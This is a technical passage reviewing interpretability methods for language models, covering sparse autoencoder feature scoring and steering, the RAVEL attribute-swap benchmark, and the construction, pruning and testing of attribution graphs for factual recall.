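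For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. They took the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and calculated

$$S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{original}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank in the model's prediction, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The score is high if amplifying the feature makes the model likely to produce a token that the feature's direction promotes.

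Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using SAEs with about 16,000 features. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored highly on both measures. The "primary" feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than write about anything primary. In layer 22, a feature promoting "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

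Both scores were low in the middle layers, where one would expect to find many entity and attribute features. Such features can score low even if they are useful. If a feature responds to "Jordan" and promotes "basketball", its input score is zero by construction because the two words differ. Its output score may also be low because "In my experience," contains no cue for later attention heads to extract a sport. The scores change clearly from early to late layers, but they cannot distinguish an attribute feature that contributes to recall from a feature that does nothing.

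*SAEs Are Good for Steering* also describes a few features that score high on both measures, and these often promote a word that commonly follows their trigger. Amplifying a "contact" feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B made the model repeat "lenses". This resembles the pairing of trigger and output that the key-value claim predicts, but "contact lenses" is a common phrase, so the feature may encode only that one word often follows the other, rather than a fact about the world.

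In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found a similar change across layers among features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many in the early layers track the position in a sentence or paragraph. Several in the middle layers seem to have no fixed meaning. For example, one pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Some in the last layers promote words that begin with a particular letter.

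To test this, the team steered the model with such pairs and had another model judge which feature's example texts each continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered most reliably, the judge was undecided in about 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A feature that switches on when a text turns to Michael Jordan may therefore mark him only as the current topic, in which case a label based on that text would be wrong elsewhere. Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that these features have a general meaning that is hard to put into words. They also studied only very frequent features, so the finding may not apply to features for individual people.

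### When steering contradicts the label

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that steering a feature at one strength is too weak a test of its label. The label of one feature in layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B described disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and steered the feature in both directions. Without steering, 87.5% of replies contained a disclaimer. Strong suppression reduced this to 3.1%, as the label would suggest. But amplifying the feature also reduced the rate, to 34.4% at moderate strength and zero at high strength, as the model began to write about contemplation and introspection.

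Much of the amplified text was repetitive. At moderate strength, only 12 of 96 replies passed a check for repetition and varied wording, compared with 89 without steering. The result was cleaner for a similarly labelled feature in Gemma 2 2B, where the text remained about as varied as normal. Moderate suppression of that feature lowered the disclaimer rate from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share of replies written in a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The feature's label described when it was active but did not indicate that suppressing it would increase the use of "we".

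It is unclear how often this happens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features in the Qwen model and found no other clean switch, partly because strong steering had already damaged the text. They also studied tone of voice, not facts about entities. For a "basketball" feature, it makes sense to try several steering strengths and check that the text stays coherent before concluding that the label predicts the feature's effect.

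A feature's weak activity can also mislead researchers. A comment on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a later feature may combine the Golden Gate Bridge feature with others. A researcher who understands the bridge feature only when it is strongly active will then understand the later feature only in those cases.

Testing features one at a time can also miss their role. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features in Qwen3-1.7B, all related to philosophy or the model's view of itself. Suppressing any one at moderate strength left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 outputs kept the usual layout but had meaningless codes in place of content, such as "Vc. 100+" as an ingredient detail in a tomato soup recipe. The same happened in 6 of 2,400 outputs for random directions that changed the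 residual stream by the same amount. The experiment did not involve recall, but it suggests that a model could compensate when a researcher removes only one of several features for an attribute.

Even a feature that matters for an attribute may not push the output in a consistent direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared features for facts with features for operations, such as copying a random word from earlier in the prompt or applying made-up rules like "Every storpist is a stopin". They used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The factual features came from RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether one attribute can change while others stay the same, with prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of".

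The team removed each feature on many prompts and recorded how the scores of all output tokens changed. Writing $\Delta^{(i)}$ for the vector of changes on prompt $i$, they measured the average agreement between prompts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k}\cos\left(\Delta^{(i)}, \Delta^{(k)}\right)$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature has the same kind of effect every time, so one direction describes what it does. Among factual features active on enough prompts to judge, only 5 of 7,715 passed the team's test for this in one type of SAE, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in the third. In 14% to 36% of cases, depending on the SAE, the effects varied but had some simpler structure, usually a small set of shared directions. This structure was much rarer among the copying and rule features.

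Removing nine copying and rule features still reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task where the prompt assigned labels to words, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The effects of copying and rule features have to vary, because copying "apple" and copying "car" require different outputs. The effects of factual features may vary for a similar reason. Removing a "France" feature could favour "Japan" when the prompt asks for a country and "Spanish" when it asks for a language. It could therefore be an attribute feature even if steering with it has no single predictable effect.

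However, the selection of factual features was loose. Between 40% and 59% of the selected features had measurable effects on fewer than eight prompts, and many others had no clear pattern. Hoang and colleagues also tested only one layer of one model, so the rates may differ in other layers or models.

### Which layer wrote the attribute

The Bryant experiment supports part of the enrichment claim. Claude 3 Sonnet had active features for unstated attributes by its middle layer, and removing them made the right answer less likely. But Templeton and colleagues ranked features across the whole prompt, so the ranking alone does not show whether the Lakers feature affected the answer at "Bryant" or at a later word such as "basketball". It also does not show which part of the model added the attribute.

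A residual-stream SAE cannot settle the second point, because its input is a sum. If $w$ is a feature's encoder direction and $x^0$ is the token's initial vector, then before bias and ReLU the feature's activation after layer $\ell$ is

$$w \cdot x^{\ell} = w \cdot x^0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} w \cdot a^j + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} w \cdot m^j$$

where $a^j$ and $m^j$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $j$. Suppose this sum is 2 for a "basketball" feature at "Jordan". The MLP layers might contribute 1.5, attention 0.4 and the initial vector 0.1, or attention might contribute 1.5 and the MLP layers 0.4. The SAE would show the same activation in both cases, but only the first would fit the enrichment claim well.

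Attention is a realistic alternative. In a text that begins "The NBA star Michael Jordan", attention heads can copy basketball information from "NBA" to "Jordan" without recalling it from memory. The short test prompt has no word like "NBA" to copy from, but some heads might produce the attribute from the name itself. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found heads whose weights link subjects to attributes, although those heads act at the end of the prompt.

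Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features with every neuron in the preceding MLP layers. For 82% of the features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. This is evidence that most features don't come from single neurons, but it doesn't distinguish between features written by many neurons together and features written by attention.

Researchers can calculate the terms of the sum separately, but a large MLP term would not prove that the MLP layers looked up the fact. The layers could be strengthening an attribute that attention had already brought to the token. A better test would cancel the MLP outputs at the subject and check whether the attribute feature disappears. Geva, Bastings and colleagues ran this test using vocabulary words instead of features. An attribute feature in a transcoder at "Jordan" would also be more direct evidence of enrichment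 than one in an SAE, provided its input is the player's name and not an attribute that was already there.

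## Can one attribute be changed without the others?

Removing the Lakers feature made Claude 3 Sonnet less likely to answer correctly about Kobe Bryant, but did not show whether the model represents his team separately from other facts about him. A stricter test changes one attribute and checks the rest. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) gives the example of Toronto. If some features encode Toronto's country, setting them to their values for Tokyo should make the model place Toronto in Japan. If those features encode nothing else, the model should still answer "North America" when asked for Toronto's continent.

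### Giving Toronto the country of Tokyo

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark around this idea. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For a city, the attributes are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The basic operation is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the activation on one input with its value on another input. With an SAE, it takes four steps:

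1. Run the model on "Toronto is a city in the country of" and encode the residual stream at "Toronto" into features.
2. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and encode the residual stream at "Tokyo".
3. Choose a set $F$ of country features and copy their activations from Tokyo to Toronto, leaving Toronto's other features alone.
4. Decode the result, put it back at "Toronto" and let the model finish the prompt.

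Written out for feature $i$, the third step is

$$z_i' = \begin{cases} z_i^{\text{Tokyo}} & \text{if } i \in F \\ z_i^{\text{Toronto}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researcher then makes the same swap on prompts that ask for Toronto's continent, language and so on. Let $A$ be the attribute to change, $E$ the original entity (Toronto) and $E'$ the entity that supplies the new values (Tokyo). The benchmark has three scores:

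$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = P(\text{answer} = A_{E'} \mid \text{the prompt asks for } A)$$

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \text{average over } B \neq A \text{ of } P(\text{answer} = B_E \mid \text{the prompt asks for } B)$$

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\right]$$

The cause score measures how often the swap makes the model place Toronto in Japan, and the isolation score measures how often the model's answers about Toronto's other attributes stay the same. The disentangle score, which is the average of the two, is easy to misread because a method can reach about 50% without separating any attributes. Swapping no features leaves every answer unchanged, which gives an isolation score near 100% and a cause score near zero. A swap that made the model treat Toronto as Tokyo in every respect would reverse those scores and give the same average.

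### High isolation, low cause

Huang and colleagues ran the benchmark on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. For cities, they intervened on the residual stream at the last token of the name, after layer 16 of 32. They used 800 cities whose attributes the model recalled reliably, and tested each method on cities held out from that method's training data.

Their SAE had 16,384 features. To find those for "country", they trained a linear classifier to predict a city's country from the feature activations and kept the features with large weights. They compared the SAE with three other ways of dividing up the activation:

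- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. A classifier again selects among them.
- A learned mask selects individual dimensions of the residual stream. Training adjusts the mask until swapping the selected dimensions produces the new city's answer.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) also trains on the desired answers, but it can choose any directions, not just the existing dimensions.

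If the rows of $W$ are the perpendicular directions that DAS has learned, each of length 1, its swap is

$$h' = (I - W^{\top}W)\,h^{\text{Toronto}} + W^{\top}W\,h^{\text{Tokyo}}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at the city's name. The product $W^{\top}W$ picks out the part of the activation that lies along those directions. DAS and the mask can train for the cause score alone or for both scores together.

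| Method, city attributes in Llama 2 7B | Isolation (%) | Cause (%) | Disentangle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 35.2 | 42.2 | 38.7 |
| SAE | 81.9 | 23.7 | 52.8 |
| Mask, trained for cause | 52.6 | 61.0 | 56.8 |
| Mask, trained for both | 63.8 | 59.9 | 61.8 |
| DAS, trained for cause | 51.3 | 73.0 | 62.1 |
| DAS, trained for both | 89.8 | 57.1 | 73.4 |

The SAE's isolation score is the second highest in the table, but its cause score is the lowest. Its swaps produced the new city's attribute in fewer than a quarter of cases. A swap that rarely changes the intended answer will rarely change any other answer, so the high isolation score is weak evidence that the features are specific. For language, the SAE reached 91.8% isolation with a cause score of 5.0%.

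Country, the attribute in the Toronto example, showed the opposite pattern. The SAE's cause score was 70.0% and its isolation score 40.4%, so the swap usually changed a city's country as intended but also changed most of its other attributes. Huang and colleagues report the best combined score for each attribute, and the SAE reached its best scores by swapping either too little or too much. Averaged over all five kinds of entity, its disentangle score was 48.6%, roughly what making no swap would achieve.

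The SAE had two disadvantages. A feature that helps a classifier predict the country may not be one the model uses to answer, whereas the masks and DAS were trained directly on the model's answers. The SAE also reconstructs activations imperfectly, so it can alter an answer even when no feature is changed. PCA, DAS and the masks don't have this problem.

### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger removed the first handicap by training a mask to choose the SAE features too. They tested four published SAEs for GPT-2 small: one from OpenAI, one from the researcher Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo that were also trained to preserve the model's predictions. To make the task easy, they kept only single-token cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small gave correctly when prompted with five worked examples. This left 40 cities, from which they made 3,200 interventions, half aimed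 at the country and half at the continent.

The baseline was the individual dimensions of the residual stream. These are called neurons in the paper, although they are not the hidden units of an MLP layer. DAS served as an upper reference point.

| Method, GPT-2 small | Disentangle, layer 1 (%) | Disentangle, layer 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94–96 | 94–96 |
| Individual dimensions | 71–72 | 72–73 |
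| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43–45 | 62–64 |
| Apollo SAEs | 52–59 | 39–44 |

Only the OpenAI SAE matched the individual dimensions. Imperfect reconstruction was part of the problem. When GPT-2 small ran on reconstructed layer 5 activations with no swap, it still recalled between 61% and 90% of the city facts, depending on the SAE and the attribute.

Even the scores around 70% probably overstate the separation. The 40 cities form 1,600 ordered pairs, which is also the number of interventions for each attribute, so the data probably include many pairs on the same continent. For such a pair, the continent counts as correct whether or not the swap changed anything. With the OpenAI SAE and the individual dimensions, the country was right in 88% to 98% of cases and the continent in only 46% to 53%, whichever of the two was meant to change. Swapping nearly everything to change the country,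 and nearly nothing to change the continent, would produce the same pattern. The masks over individual dimensions did almost exactly this, selecting 88% to 89% of the dimensions for country and 12% for continent.

### SAEBench and the missing error term

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included RAVEL in *SAEBench*, a larger set of tests for SAEs. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly to compare the designs, and concentrated on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Their version of RAVEL covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. Like Chaudhary and Geiger, they selected features with a learned mask, which they trained on 7,000 examples split evenly between cause and isolation. A combination of DAS and a mask scored 87%, which they treat as the level a good SAE should approach.

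Matryoshka SAEs scored best at the usual sparsity of 40 to 200 active features per token. SAEs with more than 400 active features tended to score higher still. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one feature. Absorption would have this effect. If a "Toronto" feature contains both Canada and North America, no choice of features can swap one without the other.

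They also had to decide whether to add the error term, the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, back after the swap. If $x$ is the original activation at "Toronto", $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $\hat{x}'$ the reconstruction after the swap, the model would then continue from

$$x' = \hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x})$$

On RAVEL, restoring the error term lowered the cause score and often cut the disentangle score by about 2 percentage points, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out. A plausible explanation is that the error term still contains information about the original country, Canada, which counteracts the change to the new country. If so, the published scores slightly overstate how well the SAEs perform, because the test removes information that the features missed.

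### Scores since 2025

Results for individual SAEs vary with the attribute. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, applied SAEBench to one of Google DeepMind's published SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE scored 57% to 60% on the three city attributes and 78% to 87% on the three laureate attributes. They had first removed half of the weights in the model's attention and MLP matrices, so the SAE may score differently on the intact model.

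*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an average of 71.7% for one group of newer SAEs for layer 12 of the same model, with 69.8% for cause and 73.6% for isolation. These two scores are far more balanced than those of the SAE in Llama 2 7B, so the swaps now usually change the intended attribute. However, the model, the attributes and the way of choosing features also differ between the two results, so better SAEs may account for only part of the improvement.

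Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether such a score is good evidence about the features. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed the encoder or decoder at random values, or kept the decoder directions close to a random starting point. On RAVEL, the restricted versions scored 73% and the ordinary ones 72%. The SAEs had 73,728 features for an activation with 2,304 dimensions, so many directions were available to a learned mask. The mask may have combined features that individually mean little into a usable "country" direction.

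The third kind of restriction is fairly loose, since a direction that has to stay near its starting point can still move enough to learn something. The result also depends on the test. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes edits to just two, four or six features on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. SAEs trained for the task did much better than versions with random directions, but SAEs trained on general text did no better than the random ones. Limiting the number of swapped features might therefore make RAVEL better at detecting whether an SAE has learned anything.

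Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of tasks in *MIB* and likewise found that DAS was the best method and that SAE features were no better than individual dimensions. Most of their four main tasks do not involve recalling facts, but one consists of school science questions.

### Poor dictionaries or entangled facts

A weak score may mean that the SAE has missed directions that the model uses. It may also mean that the model doesn't store the attributes separately, in which case no dictionary could separate them.

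For country and continent in GPT-2 small, the evidence suggests that the SAEs are the obstacle to changing one attribute without the other. Chaudhary and Geiger argue that the high DAS scores show that the model has separate sets of directions for the two attributes, and that an SAE whose features covered those directions could do equally well. Korznikov and colleagues showed how an SAE can miss such directions, using artificial data whose 3,200 true features were all known. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of all the features, almost all of them among the most frequent.

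DAS is a biased benchmark, though, because it is trained on the answers it is supposed to produce. In GPT-2 small, the training and test pairs also came from the same 40 cities. The test on Llama 2 7B was harder because it used new cities, and the best version of DAS changed the intended attribute only 57.1% of the time.

Some attributes seem to be entangled in the model itself. Huang and colleagues could not fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, with any of five supervised methods, although they could separate language from continent. Entanglement can also reflect sensible reasoning. If Llama 2 7B infers a city's language from its country, then changing Toronto's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese, but RAVEL scores that as a failure of isolation.

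The SAEBench figures roughly show how much each explanation contributes. A typical recent SAE scores about 28 points below perfect on Gemma 2 2B, and the supervised method scores about 15 points higher than the SAE. Those 15 points probably come from flaws in the SAEs or in the way the mask selects features, although the supervised method also trained for five times as many passes over the data. The other 13 could come from entanglement in the model or from the limits of DAS.

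### What the swaps imply about enrichment

Swaps that DAS learned on some cities succeeded on new cities more often than not, which supports the claim that attributes are already present at the subject. If the residual stream at "Toronto" contained only the city's identity, with no country information in a form shared between cities, these swaps should have failed on new cities.

Not every attribute can be changed without the others. Llama 2 7B answered questions about Nobel laureates with 94.3% accuracy, but no method in the comparison could reliably transfer a birth year between laureates it had not trained on. PCA, the SAE, DAS and the masks all had cause scores below 3%. The basic version of DAS reached 72.7% for a laureate's field. The model may store a birth year together with the person's identity and compute it only when a prompt requires it. An athlete's sport is more like a laureate's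 field, since many people share it.

Huang and colleagues intervened only at the last token of a name, so they could also have missed information elsewhere. *HyperDAS* (2025) describes a way to automate the search over layers and tokens.

The scores also change across layers roughly as the MLP account predicts. In Llama 2 7B, DAS could change a city's country fairly often from layer 8 onwards, and isolation rose from about 50% to 80% between layers 8 and 16. In GPT-2 small, the DAS score at the city's name fell after layer 7. Chaudhary and Geiger attribute this to the model moving the information to other tokens, which fits the extraction claim.

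These swaps all act on the residual stream, so they can't show whether MLP layers or attention wrote the attributes. Gupte and colleagues also tested an SAE on MLP outputs in their reduced Gemma model, and it scored 47% to 59% on city attributes, close to what making no change would score. This is only weak evidence that MLP layers don't write the attributes, because if several of them contribute information about Toronto's country, swapping features in one layer leaves the other layers' contributions in place.

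## How an attribution graph is built and tested

Swapping features in the residual stream can show that the model represents a city's country at the position of the city's name, but not which layer added that information or which later steps use it. An attribution graph traces these connections for a single prompt. Most of its nodes are transcoder features, and each edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method from the transcoder graphs of Dunefsky and colleagues. A researcher builds the graph in a simplified copy of the model and then tests it in the original model.

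### Making the model linear for one prompt

The researcher first replaces every MLP layer with its transcoder and keeps the original attention layers. This replacement model can run by itself, but reconstruction errors build up from layer to layer, so its results drift away from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on text where their 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even with their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's only half the time.

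The next step removes this drift. The researcher runs the original model on the prompt and records, for every layer $\ell$ and token $i$, how far the transcoder's reconstruction $\hat{m}$ is from the real MLP output $m$:

$$\varepsilon_i^{\ell} = m_i^{\ell} - \hat{m}_i^{\ell}$$

Adding these error terms back as constants makes every activation and the final prediction match the original exactly. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the local replacement model, because the match holds only on this prompt. If "Jordan" were replaced with another name, the stored errors would be wrong. The exact match is not evidence that the transcoders compute their outputs the way the MLP layers do, since the error terms would produce it for any transcoder.

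Attention and normalization still make the path from one feature to the next nonlinear. An attention head compares tokens to compute its attention pattern, which sets the weight each token gets, and then applies a fixed matrix to the weighted vectors. Normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each layer. The researcher freezes the attention patterns and the divisors at their values from the original run, which leaves the features' activation functions as the only nonlinear steps. Because the patterns are frozen, the graph shows what a head moved from a token but not why it attended to that token.

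### Why the edges into a feature add up

The graph has four kinds of node: the initial vectors of the tokens, the active features, the error terms, and the output tokens that the model considers likely. A feature that is active on two tokens appears as two nodes. For a source feature $s$ and a target $t$, the edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} k_t \cdot \left(J^{\ell} d_s^{\ell}\right)$$

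Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the decoder direction it writes to layer $\ell$, and $k_t$ is the target's encoder direction. The matrix $J^{\ell}$ carries a vector from the source's token and layer to the target's through the frozen model. It adds up every route through attention heads and the residual stream, and each head on a route multiplies the vector by its attention weight and its own matrix. With a CLT, the sum over $\ell$ covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads, while with per-layer transcoders it has a single term.

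For a token's initial vector or an error term, the whole vector replaces $a_s d_s$. When the target is an output token, $k_t$ is the direction the model uses to score that token. An error node has no incoming edges, so tracing backwards stops there.

A feature's pre-activation is the number that its encoder computes before ReLU or JumpReLU. It is the dot product of $k_t$ with the residual stream $x$. In the local replacement model, $x$ is a sum of vectors, each of which began at one node and arrived through linear steps. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so, apart from constant bias terms,

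$$h_t = k_t \cdot x = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The edges therefore account for the whole input to a feature. Attention has no nodes of its own in the graph, which matters for the MLP account. If an MLP layer produces "basketball" at "Jordan", a feature for it can appear there, but if an attention head produces it directly from the name, the graph shows only an edge from an earlier node to a later feature or to the output.

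Software runs one backward pass for each target node to calculate all the edges into that node at once. A backward pass is the procedure that computes gradients in training. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features and reports times ranging from seconds for Qwen 3 0.6B to a minute or two for the 14B model.

### A graph with four nodes

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the graph has these nodes:

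- a "Michael Jordan" feature at "Jordan" in layer 1, with activation 2 and decoder direction (1, 0)
- an error node at the same place, with the vector (0, 0.4)
- a "basketball" feature at "of" in layer 2, with encoder direction (1, 1) and decoder direction (0, 2)
- the output token "basketball", which the model scores along the direction (0.4, 1)

One attention head in layer 2 copies the vector at "Jordan" to "of", scaled by one half but otherwise unchanged. To keep the graph small, this example takes the first feature's activation as given and assumes that the tokens' initial vectors and the biases contribute nothing else and that the normalization divisors are 1.

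| Edge | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" → "basketball" feature | 2 × 0.5 × (1, 0)·(1, 1) | 1.0 |
| Error → "basketball" feature | 0.5 × (0, 0.4)·(1, 1) | 0.2 |
| "Michael Jordan" → output | 2 × 0.5 × (1, 0)·(0.4, 1) | 0.4 |
| Error → output | 0.5 × (0, 0.4)·(0.4, 1) | 0.2 |
| "basketball" feature → output | 1.2 × (0, 2)·(0.4, 1) | 2.4 |

The two edges into the "basketball" feature add up to 1.2. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the feature's activation in the last row is also 1.2. The three edges into the output add up to a score of 3.0. Running the toy model directly gives the same numbers. The MLP output at "Jordan" is (2, 0.4), the head delivers (1, 0.2) to "of", and the dot product of that second vector with (1, 1) is 1.2.

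The graph also predicts that without the "Michael Jordan" feature, the "basketball" feature would fall to 0.2 and the output score to 0.6. Of the 2.4-point drop in the output score, 0.4 comes from the direct edge and 2.0 from the path through the "basketball" feature.

### Pruning the graph

Real graphs are far larger. With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by their influence on the output through all paths, direct and indirect. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

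$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

In the toy graph, the "basketball" feature gets 83% of its input from "Michael Jordan" and 17% from the error node. The output gets 80% of its input from the "basketball" feature, 13% directly from "Michael Jordan" and 7% directly from the error node. The influence of "Michael Jordan" on the output is therefore 0.13 + 0.80 × 0.83 ≈ 0.8. The "basketball" feature also has an influence of 0.8, and the error node has an influence of about 0.2.

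Pruning then keeps the smallest set of top-ranked nodes that accounts for 80% of the total influence, and the edges that account for 98% of the influence left after the other nodes are removed. In the toy graph, this removes the error node. Because the ranking uses absolute values, a feature that strongly suppresses the answer can also rank highly.

At the default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while the behaviour explained falls by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, which indicates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes other than errors. Pruned nodes count as errors. They chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the trade-off looks like this:

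| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The influence score predicted the size of the change better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. Pruning by influence is therefore reasonable, but it could still remove a step in recall that consists of many weak features.

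### Grouping features by hand

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues study the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them into one supernode.

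Members of a supernode should generally promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction. Depending on the question, the researchers group features that are active in similar contexts or features that have similar effects or edges. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering decoder directions or edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They describe the process as somewhat subjective and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

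How researchers group features into boxes affects what a simplified graph can show about recall. A box labelled "basketball" may contain features for the sport, the league and its players, and a researcher who grouped them differently could find a different number of steps between the name and the answer. The simplified graphs also leave out features that the researchers consider necessary but uninteresting, and Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the behaviour these graphs explain.

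Several groups have since tried to automate the grouping of features. *ADAG* (2026) clusters features with similar incoming and outgoing effects, and keeps apart those that push the output in opposite directions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has GPT-5 mini group the 50 most influential features, assign the rest to groups in batches, and then refine the result. The instructions separate features that represent a concept from features that promote saying the word. This distinction matters for factual recall because a "basketball" feature at "Jordan" could be evidence of enrichment, while a "say basketball" feature at the last token could not.

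*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by fixed rules and then tests them. It suppresses the features labelled with one entity, amplifies those labelled with another, and compares the result with the effect of changing other features that have the same total influence. Without that comparison, success in swapping entities this way might show only that the chosen features were influential, regardless of their labels.

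### Steering in the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by steering features in the original model. Adding or subtracting a CLT feature's decoder direction at every layer it writes to can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the output of layer 3 depends partly on that of layer 2. Changing layer 2 already changes layer 3, and the intervention at layer 3 then adds to that change.

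Their solution, constrained patching, works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature, a factor $M$ by which to multiply its activation, and a range of layers.
3. For each layer in the range, fix the MLP output at $\tilde{m}^{\ell} = m^{\ell} + (M - 1)\,a_s\,d_s^{\ell}$.
4. Let the model run on from the end of the range. Later MLP layers respond freely, but the attention patterns stay frozen.

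Setting $M$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to −1 reverses it. The MLP outputs inside the range are fixed in advance, so they change only by the intended amount.

Some confirmations from this test are trivial. If a researcher removes the "Michael Jordan" feature in layer 1 of the toy model, the "basketball" feature has to fall from 1.2 to 0.2, because the calculation uses the same decoder direction, frozen head and encoder direction as the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects between features are nearly forced to agree with the graph, and are guaranteed to agree when the range ends at the layer where the target feature takes its input.

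The change alters the input to the neurons in the original model's layer 2 MLP, which has no "basketball" feature. If the transcoder imitates that layer well, the score for "basketball" should fall by the 2.0 points that depend on the intermediate step. It could fall by less if other neurons compensate or if the real layer doesn't respond to the change as the transcoder does.

The result also depends on which layers are patched. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and above that promote the letters of the answer. If the patched range includes those layers, their MLP outputs can't change in response, and the measured effect on "DAG" shrinks. For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues ended the range at the layer that suppressed the answer most, which favours finding an effect.

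In that example, reversing the features for each word weakened the features for its initial letter, as expected from the graph. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features that promote "DA". However, scaling the single feature in the "A" supernode by a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, while a factor of −5 had a clear effect. Researchers often need such exaggerated changes, probably because the labelled features make up only part of the mechanism, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

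In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded the effect on later features. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and measured effect was 0.72. Each intervention covered three layers, starting with the one where the feature reads its input, so some of this agreement probably reflects direct effects that had to match.

Another control tests whether a feature acts through other features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studies prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Amplifying features for the planned word made Qwen 3 models more likely to write "an" where they had failed to. When the researchers held all other features fixed, leaving only direct effects, amplification hurt as often as it helped. The improvement therefore seems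 to depend on the intermediate features in the graph. The same comparison could test whether a "Michael Jordan" feature needs a "basketball" feature to produce the answer.

### circuit-tracer and its per-layer transcoders

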